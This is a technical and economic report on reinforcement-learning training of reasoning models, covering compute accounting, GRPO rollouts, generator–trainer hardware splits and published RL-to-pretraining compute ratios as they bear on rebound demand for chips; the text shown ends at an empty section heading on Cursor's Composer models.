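# Reinforcement-learning training of reasoning models as a source of demand for compute

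## How reasoning models are trained and what a rebound in compute demand is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. The first stage of training, pretraining, used to take nearly all of the computing power. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems whose answers a computer program can check. RL once used a small share of the computing power, but some developers now say it uses about as much as pretraining. Whether RL can sustain demand for computing power as that power gets cheaper depends on both machine learning and economics.

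### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to calculate the probability of every possible next token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve those probabilities by some measure. Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters. Its initial pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

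Take one arithmetic problem: a school orders 17 boxes of 12 pencils, 9 pencils arrive broken, and the question is how many are usable. (The answer is 195.)

In pretraining, the problem might turn up on a web page of exercises. The model receives the page up to some point and assigns probabilities to the next token, and training then raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the page has "17 × 12 = 204", training shifts the parameters towards predicting 204. It would shift them just as much towards a misprint, because pretraining gives every token the same weight whatever its quality (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Pretraining produces the base model. Given the pencil problem, a base model may well answer it, but it may also carry on with exercise 2, since a page of exercises often continues that way.

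Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Someone pairs the problem with a good response ("17 boxes of 12 make 204 pencils; taking away 9 leaves 195"), and the model trains on the response with the same next-token method. But the response has to be written first, often by another reasoning model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from o3-mini.

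RL needs only the problem and the number 195. The model writes, say, eight complete attempts, called rollouts. A program compares each final answer with 195 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose three attempts succeed. In one widely used method, the training program compares each reward with the group's average, here 3/8, then makes the tokens of the three successful attempts more probable and those of the five failures less probable. The updated model writes fresh attempts at this or other problems, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has shown the model how to multiply 17 by 12, and training reinforces any attempt that ends at 195, including a lucky one with a mistake in the middle. The problem, its check and any tools the model may use make up an environment. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. DeepSeek's R1 work made the method famous because,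 as Wang and colleagues recount, it got a base model to produce long chains of reasoning without any supervised reasoning examples.

Real pipelines have more steps. Olmo 3 also went through mid-training (a shorter round of next-token training on selected text) and a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A FLOP is an arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and Our World in Data (2025) describes it as the main measure of training computation. Running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP. Learning from that token takes roughly another 4N, because the program works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, a rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Estimation* derives in this way. For Olmo 3 32B, which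 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing rollouts takes only about 2N FLOP per token, because the model writes the tokens without learning from them.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI training, occupied for one hour. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, but delays in memory and networking keep real runs well below that; Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30–50% for large runs. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, record 1.05 million H100-hours for the Olmo pretraining run. At peak speed that would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run extracted something like 28% of what the chips could do in principle. (Ettinger and colleagues give 41% for the training software itself. Crashes and restarts probably explain much of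 the difference.)

Dollar cost is GPU-hours multiplied by the chip's hourly price. Ettinger and colleagues value an H100-hour at $2. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses $1.50 for the older A100, whose peak speed is less than a third of the H100's. At those prices, a run of 8,000 H100-hours costs slightly more than one of 10,000 A100-hours ($16,000 against $15,000) and offers about 2.6 times the arithmetic. The A100 run therefore ranks first by GPU-hours but second by dollar cost and by arithmetic.

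The larger discrepancy comes from how busy the chips are. Here are two stages of Olmo 3 32B's training, with GPU-hours and energy from Morrison and colleagues and FLOP worked out from the rules above:

| | One mid-training run | RL for the reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on | 100 billion | 18.7 billion |
| FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² | about 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours | 14,549 | 95,900 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $29,000 | $192,000 |
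| Data-centre energy | 20 MWh | 98 MWh |

The RL run did about a quarter of the arithmetic but occupied chips for 6.6 times as long. The FLOP figure is based on the assumption that the model generated about as many tokens as it trained on. Some rollouts are unused, so the true figure may be higher, but the RL run would still have done less arithmetic unless the model generated about 13 or more tokens for each one it trained on. The run occupied chips for so long partly because the chips that updated the parameters spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts.

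People describe RL's size with two measures, and both depend on the unit of compute. The RL-to-pretraining ratio is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, and a ratio of 1 is parity. The RL share is RL compute divided by all the training compute of the final model. If the other stages are small, a ratio of r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r), so parity is a share of 50% and a ratio of 0.25 is a share of 20%. The ratio for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B is about 0.005 in FLOP and 0.09 in GPU-hours, a roughly twentyfold difference, so a ratio quoted without its unit is close to useless.

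Estimates of training compute also depend on what is counted. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. By the same logic, failed rollouts belong in the total, and they also feed into the parameter updates. Totals usually exclude experiments and abandoned runs. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 family went to development rather than the final runs, so a developer's demand for chips can be several times what the final model's training compute would suggest.

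### What pretraining compute buys

The standard account of pretraining's returns comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token (lower is better), and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

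E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters N, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens D. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but by less and less. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best use of a growing budget is to raise N and D in equal proportion.

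Their published constants had a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, at odds with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used for their own large model, while the corrected ones imply about 20. With the corrected constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives:

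| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 630 billion | 2.025 | 0.106 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 0.070 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.909 | 0.046 |

Charts of such results normally put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, say ten. A straight line on that chart means log-linear returns, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance. The gain per dollar therefore falls steeply. If reaching some level costs $1 million, the next equal gain brings the total to $10 million and the one after that to $100 million. Pretraining loss does somewhat worse than log-linear. Each tenfold increase in the table yields about two thirds of the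 improvement from the previous one, so the curve flattens even on the logarithmic axis. The formula doesn't show how much a given fall in loss is worth to a user.

Text is the other constraint. Each tenfold increase in compute in the table calls for about 3.2 times as much text. If the supply stopped at 2 trillion tokens, the third term would stay at 0.066 and no number of parameters could bring the loss below 1.88. (The formula assumes fresh text throughout, so it has nothing to offer on training repeatedly on the same pages.)

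### Rebound and elasticity

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had coincided with rising coal consumption in Britain. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but people found so many new uses for the cheaper power that total consumption rose. Economists call the extra use a rebound, and it can cancel some or all of the expected saving. If the rebound exceeds 100% of that saving, total use goes up. Economists call this backfire, and *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) uses the same term.

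Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases for each one percent fall in price. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, gives the usual definition that demand is elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on compute. A new generation of chips then does twice the arithmetic for the same price per chip, so the price of a FLOP halves. If the developer still needed the same amount of compute, it could buy half as many chips and spend $50 million.

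| Compute bought | Spending | Chips in use | Elasticity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half | $75 million | down by a quarter | 0.58 | 50% |
| Doubles | $100 million | unchanged | 1 | 100% |
| Triples | $150 million | up by half | 1.58 | 200% |

When the price halves, the elasticity is the exponent that turns 2 into the growth factor of purchases. In the first row, purchases grow by a factor of 1.5, which is 2 to the power 0.58, so the elasticity is 0.58. Dividing the 50% rise in purchases by the 50% fall in price would give 1, but that method works only for small changes. Spending falls in this row because a price cut raises total spending only if elasticity is above 1, the same threshold that *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies to the AI industry.

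The chip column depends on why compute got cheaper. If the chips stay the same and their rental price halves, the number in use rises by half, doubles or triples, just as purchases do, even in the first row, where spending falls. So demand for compute can grow in FLOP without growing in dollars or chips.

Published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rented cloud computing range from below 1 to above 1. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and more recent studies with averages of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. None of these estimates measures demand for AI training.

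### Why a second stage of training matters

Demand for pretraining compute could become inelastic if new text runs short, or if developers decide that lowering the loss by another 0.05 isn't worth ten times the compute. Neither is certain, but if either happened, the price of a FLOP could fall by three quarters while purchases for pretraining hardly changed. The cheaper compute might then go unused unless another stage of training could use it.

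RL is the obvious candidate for a rebound in compute demand, because the model writes most of its own training material. A developer has to supply problems and ways to check the answers, and can then spend more compute on each problem by asking for more attempts or longer ones. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) calls reasoning models' demand for compute "virtually unbounded", with no natural saturation point as long as more compute yields better performance. The claim depends almost entirely on that condition. Epoch AI, which expected RL to have room to grow, also warned that suitable problems are limited and that skills trained on mathematics and code may not carry over to vaguer tasks. Even if performance keeps improving, demand is elastic only if the next tenfold increase in RL compute produces an improvement that somebody will pay for.

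## What uses the compute in a reinforcement-learning run

An RL run alternates between generating rollouts and learning from them, hundreds or thousands of times. Generating the rollouts usually takes most of the time, even though learning from them takes most of the arithmetic. This difference explains much about which chips RL needs and how many.

### One step of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a recipe they call ScaleRL. A typical step went like this:

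1. The training program draws 48 problems from a set of about 53,000.
2. The model writes 16 rollouts for each problem, 768 in all, with up to about 14,000 tokens in each.
3. A checking program gives each rollout a reward, in this case +1 or −1.
4. The training program calculates an advantage for every rollout, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same problem.
5. The program updates the model's parameters (also called weights) in favour of rollouts with positive advantages and against those with negative ones.
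6. The new weights go to the chips that write rollouts, and the next step begins.

For a group of G rollouts, where rollout i has reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the G rollouts)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, also divides this by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Here is how it works out for groups of four, with rewards of 1 and 0:

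| Rewards | Average | Advantages | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | all 0 | all 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

A lone success is reinforced more strongly than either of two successes in a group, because its reward is further above the group's average. In the last two rows every advantage is zero, so the rollouts have no effect on the weights. Generating them still took compute, and a group of four failures on a hard problem may well use more than four successes on an easy one, because the attempts run longer.

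Groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail are common when problems are too easy or too hard for the model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts agree with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 attempts, this almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens about 19% of the time at p = 0.9 and 85% of the time at p = 0.99. A fixed set of problems therefore produces more wasted groups as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues left these groups out of the update and permanently removed any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts. Both changes improved results. The DAPO method draws further problems until the batch is full, which keeps the update large but requires generating more attempts.

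Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate minor differences between attempts when the reward includes more than correctness. Cursor, a maker of coding software, also rewarded its Composer 2 model for things like style and brevity. If all the attempts in a group are equally correct, their rewards differ only slightly, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies those differences. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives this as the reason for skipping the division. In Khatri and colleagues' tests on mathematics, where rewards depended only on whether the answer was right, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

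### Counting the arithmetic

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N, where N is the number of parameters. A run that trains once on every token the model generates therefore uses about 8N FLOP per token, a quarter of it for generation. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters.

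Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL training required about 2 trillion generated tokens. Its estimate for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning is about 460 million tokens (90 steps × 64 problems per step × 8 rollouts per problem × 10,000 tokens per rollout).

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 37 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens generated | 2 trillion | 460 million |
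| Generation, at 2N per token | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Training, at 6N per token | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Total | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Epoch's estimate for R1 is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with the total here. Its estimate for Phi-4-reasoning is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, because Epoch counted only the 6N for training. The omission hardly matters, since Epoch read the average of 10,000 tokens per rollout off a chart, and the error in that reading could easily be larger. By these estimates, R1's run used over 10,000 times as much compute as Phi-4-reasoning's. R1 has only 2.6 times as many active parameters, and the rest of the difference comes from the number of tokens.

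Epoch's estimate for R1 is probably too high. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for the RL training of R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained from the same base model. An H800 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so those hours would provide 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed, or about 1.1 × 10²³ at a more realistic 30% utilization. Eight-bit arithmetic would raise the full-speed limit, perhaps doubling it. R1 had its own RL stages, so the two figures describe different runs, but R1's RL would have had to use several times as much compute as R1-Zero's to match Epoch's estimate.

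The 8N rule can also underestimate the compute needed. If a share z of the groups is uninformative and the program drops them before training, the compute per trained token rises to 6N + 2N/(1 − z), which is 10N when half the groups are dropped. Many recipes also run each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model to check how far the new one has drifted, which adds another 2N.

The larger omission concerns agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. After writing a command, an agent has to read the output, which might be a long file or a page of error messages, and each input token also takes about 2N FLOP to process. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a large run for a model with 23.4 billion active parameters. The software reused stored results for over 94% of the input, but for much of the run the remaining input tokens still outnumbered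 the generated ones. If the two numbers are equal, the run uses at least 10N FLOP per generated token. The total could approach 16N, because training also processes whole sequences, including text that the model only read. A FLOP estimate for an agent's training based only on generated tokens might therefore be low by almost half.

### Generators, trainers and staleness

The simplest way to organize a run is synchronous training, in which the chips alternate between generating a batch of rollouts and updating the weights. Every rollout comes from the latest version of the model, but the method leaves hardware idle. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran Composer 2's rollouts, said this wastes half of capacity.

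Asynchronous training keeps two groups of chips working at the same time. Generators write rollouts continuously, and trainers update the weights as finished rollouts arrive. Khatri and colleagues used 64 generator GPUs and 16 trainers. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate and 8 to train. Reflection's runs used up to 8,576 generator GPUs and 1,920 trainers. The smaller run in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) had 16 for generation and 8 for training. In these runs, generators make up between two thirds and about four fifths of the chips, although they do only about a quarter of the arithmetic.

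Even within the generator group, differences in rollout length waste compute. If a chip processes a fixed batch and waits for the longest rollout, more of its capacity sits idle as the others finish. Ettinger and colleagues calculated that this would have wasted up to 54% of their generation compute, since the average rollout had 14,628 tokens and the maximum was about 32,000. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new rollout whenever one finishes. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) combines it with in-flight weight updates, where the generators pause briefly to load new weights and then continue their unfinished rollouts.

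The drawback of all this is that rollouts can be stale. By the time a long one reaches the trainers, they may have updated the weights several times, so the model learns from attempts that its current version might not make. The usual correction compares the probability of each token under the two versions. If a token had a 20% chance under the old weights and has a 30% chance under the current ones, the training program multiplies that token's effect by 1.5, up to some cap. This works well only when the two versions are similar, so developers limit the lag.

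Limiting the lag also uses compute. Some systems discard rollouts that are too old, and many have to recompute stored results after a weight change. *History Rhymes* (2025) counts both as wasted GPU time. In Reflection's runs, the largest part of the staleness came from differences between rollouts in the same group, because attempts at the same problem progress at very different speeds. Dzhulgakov guessed that asynchronous training loses "a few percent" through imperfect updates, far less than it recovers by using the half of the compute that would otherwise sit idle. He gave no measurements, and his company sells the service in question.

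Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous designs, PPO-off-policy and PipelineRL. In PPO-off-policy, generators produce a large batch of rollouts with one version of the weights, and trainers split it into k smaller batches, making one update on each. With k = 8, the last update uses rollouts from weights that are seven versions old. In PipelineRL, the generators receive new weights after every update, even in the middle of a rollout, and the trainers pause only if they get k steps ahead.

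PipelineRL needed considerably less compute than PPO-off-policy to reach a given performance, because the chips were idle less often and the rollouts were fresher. Lags of 4 and 8 steps worked equally well. It is less clear whether PipelineRL also raises the ceiling, the performance that a recipe approaches as compute grows. The two methods' ceilings are similar according to the main text, but really different according to an appendix. When the team swapped PPO-off-policy into the finished recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceilings matched within the margin of error, so PipelineRL probably improves only speed.

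### Why generation is slow

A model has to write a rollout one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the training step, the whole rollout already exists, so a chip can process all of its tokens at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this dependence between tokens as the main reason that generation takes most of the time in a run.

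To write the next token, a chip fetches the active weights from memory and does about two operations with each. Weights usually take two bytes, and rollouts written at the same time share each fetch, so a chip writing B rollouts at once does about B operations per byte fetched. An H800 can do 989 trillion operations per second but can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, a ratio of 295. With fewer than about 300 rollouts in progress, memory is the bottleneck, and with 30 the arithmetic units run at about a tenth of their capacity. In pretraining, each fetch is used for thousands of tokens, so the memory bottleneck mostly disappears.

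Long rollouts make generation less efficient. Each rollout needs its own cache of intermediate results for all its tokens so far, and the chip has to reread that cache for every new token. Longer caches also take up more memory, so fewer rollouts fit on a chip.

In *CTRL*, Yang, Li and Wen (2026) measured how generation and training use H100 GPUs. The tensor units, the circuits that multiply matrices, were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during training, while training used only 26% of the memory bandwidth. Because the two jobs strain different parts of the chip, the researchers ran both on every GPU at once. The tensor units were active 51% of the time while the jobs ran together, but the whole process was only 10–26% faster than when the jobs took turns with the same training software. The jobs still compete for the chip, so using much of the apparently idle arithmetic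 capacity for one slows the other.

Generation took well over half of a synchronous step in most measurements from 2025 and 2026. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58–71% in the first 20 steps of a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81% and 87% for the main RL stage of its two models. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for tasks with long outputs, over 90%.

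Generation's share was lowest, at 32%, in the one of Yang and colleagues' eight results that covered programming tasks with answers of about 70 tokens. Answer length isn't the only factor, though. On one type of chip, switching from a base model to a reasoning model produced twelve times as many tokens per step, but generation's share stayed at about 70% because training on the extra tokens also took longer.

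If generation does a quarter of the arithmetic but takes 70% of the time, the chips work at about a seventh of the speed they reach in the rest of the step. They still use a lot of power during generation. Morrison and colleagues estimate that each generator GPU for Olmo 3 32B drew about 600 watts, compared with 130–220 watts for each trainer GPU, which was often idle.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, thinks the software causes this imbalance. He told Sequoia Capital that open-source generation software is inefficient, and that a well-optimized run should need only one GPU for generation for every three for training, in line with the 2N and 6N of the arithmetic. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* gives his view some support. In its experiments, speculative decoding, where a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, made generation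 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with no visible effect on accuracy. The whole step became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, because training took as long as before.

But Cassano's ratio assumes that generators always have enough rollouts in progress to keep their arithmetic units busy, and the caches of long rollouts limit how many can run at once. None of the four splits above is close to one to three. Better software will probably reduce generation's share substantially, but not to a quarter. It would also let a developer do the same run with fewer chips, and this efficiency gain could cause a rebound in demand for compute.

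### Networks and ordinary processors

Pretraining needs thousands of chips that work in sync and constantly exchange results, which in practice means one large cluster with an expensive network. The trainers in an RL run have the same requirement, but the generators don't, because a rollout needs only the few chips that hold one copy of the model, and the finished text is tiny compared with the weights.

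The trainer has to send updated weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Cursor's Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, and a full copy takes up roughly a terabyte. Sending a terabyte over a 20-gigabit-per-second link takes almost seven minutes, and a training step took between five and fifteen, so new weights could be out of date when they arrived. Cursor instead sent only the changes since the previous step, which compress to a few gigabytes because each RL update is small. Five gigabytes would cross the same link in two seconds.

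RL also uses ordinary processors (CPUs) in a way that pretraining doesn't. Checking answers to simple mathematics problems takes almost no CPU time. In the first RL stage of CantoneseLLM v2, it took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. Training an agent to write software takes far more, because every rollout needs its own working computer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and can start more than 500 a second. Some of these machines have a browser and a graphical desktop. Reflection also ran a separate fleet for this purpose, and a second model that reviewed solutions after they had passed the automatic tests. GPU-hours and FLOP for the main model exclude both the CPU work and the reviewing model.

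### Cheaper, older and scattered chips

If memory limits generation, a chip with modest arithmetic and decent memory should be good value for it. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, tested this with two cheaper chips and the H800. The last two rows follow from their figures:

| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
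| Price per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
| Arithmetic per dollar of hourly price | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Bandwidth per dollar of hourly price | 3,640 | 2,890 | 1,675 |

The H800 offers slightly more arithmetic for the money, but the BI-V150 offers more than twice the bandwidth. Li and colleagues kept training on H800s and spread generation over clusters of all three types, with a 20-gigabit link between clusters. Adding cheap chips increased the total tokens generated per second, and adding fast ones shortened the wait for the longest rollouts. Their scheduling software, which moves unfinished rollouts between chips, produced up to 48% more output than the best alternative. But the models had only 8 to 32 billion parameters. A much larger model wouldn't fit on one BI-V150,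 which has 32 GB of memory, and dividing it among many would reduce the chip's advantage.

There is less evidence on older chips. Yang and colleagues ran complete RL training for an 8-billion-parameter model on A800s, from the generation before the H100, and on RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards. *HetRL* (2025) proposes a system that spreads a whole RL run across different kinds of GPU in distant locations, partly because previous-generation chips often go underused. Dzhulgakov also said that generators can run on different generations of GPU. If older chips can also be used for RL on the largest models, they could stay in service after they stop being competitive for pretraining, and a rise in RL compute would then increase orders for new chips by less.

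Distance between sites is no longer a serious obstacle. The production run for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, with generators in both the United States and Europe. Dzhulgakov said that a cluster twice as large as theirs would have been much harder to find, so spreading out the generators made a larger run possible. When few customers were using the previous Composer model, Cursor also moved some of its own GPUs from serving that model to generating rollouts.

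## How large reinforcement learning's share of training compute has become

Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For reasoning models, published ratios of RL compute to pretraining compute range from below 0.0001 to 5.7. Some of this spread arises because some developers do far more RL than others, but a lot of it comes from differences in what each ratio includes.

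In the table below, disclosed figures come from the developer, estimated ones from outside analysts, and inferred ones from arithmetic on other published numbers. Epoch AI estimated the figures for DeepSeek-R1, Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning in May 2025. The estimates for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen are industry analysts' judgments from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

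| Date | Model | RL compute | Pretraining compute | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 2.66 million H800-hours | 0.04 | Disclosed |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.2 | Estimated |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | under 0.05 (all post-training) | Estimated |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1's | – | unknown | Growth disclosed |
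| Apr 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP (140,000 H100-hours) | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.004 | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| Apr 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | – | under 0.0001 | Estimated |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3's | – | perhaps 1 | Suggested by developer, unit unclear |
| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 32B | 95,900 H100-hours | 1.05 million H100-hours | 0.09 (0.005 in FLOP) | Hours disclosed, FLOP inferred |
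| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | over 0.1 | Disclosed |
| Jan 2026 | Qwen models | – | – | about 0.05 (all post-training) | Estimated |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | – | – | over 1 (all post-training) | Reported second-hand |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | up to 85% of total | 15% of total | up to 5.7 | Disclosed, includes continued pretraining |
| Jun 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | unknown | Inferred |
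| Oct 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | about $12 million | 0.2 | RL disclosed, pretraining inferred |
| Oct 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.9 million | about $7 million | 0.13 | RL disclosed, pretraining inferred |

### The early reasoning models

The estimated ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pretraining compute is about five times higher for R1 than for R1-Zero, although DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) records 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining, and the 100,000 hours that Khatri and colleagues cite for R1-Zero are 3.75% of that. For R1, Epoch AI calculated a ratio of about 20% in FLOP, based on an estimated 2 trillion generated tokens.

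The gap between Epoch's estimate for R1 and the record for R1-Zero comes from the amount of RL. The choice of unit, which mattered so much for Olmo 3, explains very little of it, because Epoch in effect assumed that RL uses chips as efficiently as pretraining does. Epoch put the cost of R1's RL at about $1 million, which at $2 an hour pays for 500,000 GPU-hours, or 19% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining hours. The recorded figure for R1-Zero is 100,000 hours. Even at pretraining's speed, that would be enough for only about 0.4 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Epoch assumed. R1 may have used more than R1-Zero, but recorded hours are better evidence than an estimated number of tokens.

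Measured in FLOP, R1-Zero's ratio of RL to pretraining compute is probably well below 3.75%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%. DeepSeek-V3's hours and token count suggest that its pretraining ran at about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. If R1-Zero's RL ran at 5–20%, it used between 0.5% and 2% as many FLOP as pretraining.

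For OpenAI, only the growth in RL compute is public. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 comes from an OpenAI chart of training compute against scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%, which would be very surprising if that were all the compute used to train it. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base model of GPT-4o. If that's right, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute also rose tenfold from o1 to o3, in about four months, but from an unknown starting point.

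### What xAI said about Grok 4

The first prominent claim that RL used as much compute as pretraining came in July 2025 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. The announcement plots accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against training compute, but the chart doesn't compare RL with pretraining, and the text gives no ratio. The idea of parity comes mainly from the opening slide of the launch livestream, which seemed to show equal compute for Grok 4's RL and pretraining but didn't make the unit clear.

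The slide most likely referred to GPU time. If chips reached 30% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL, both within Denain and Wu's ranges, RL would use only a third as many FLOP as pretraining for the same GPU time.

xAI's other statements at the launch are hard to reconcile with each other. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4's RL used 10 times as much compute as Grok 3's. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, while Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If Musk meant total compute, and pretraining stayed the same, Grok 4's RL would have used about nine times as much compute as its pretraining. But if only RL grew tenfold, and reached parity by doing so, then Grok 3's RL used a tenth as much as its pretraining and total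 compute didn't even double (it went from 1.1 units to 2). This fits both the slide and Palazzolo's report, so the best guess for Grok 4 is a ratio of about 1 in GPU time. It's a shaky guess.

xAI also said that it had made its training six times as compute-efficient. It could have used that gain to do the same RL on fewer chips, but it did far more RL instead. This looks like a rebound, although xAI was expanding its cluster anyway and might have done the extra RL without the efficiency gain.

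### Cursor's Composer models

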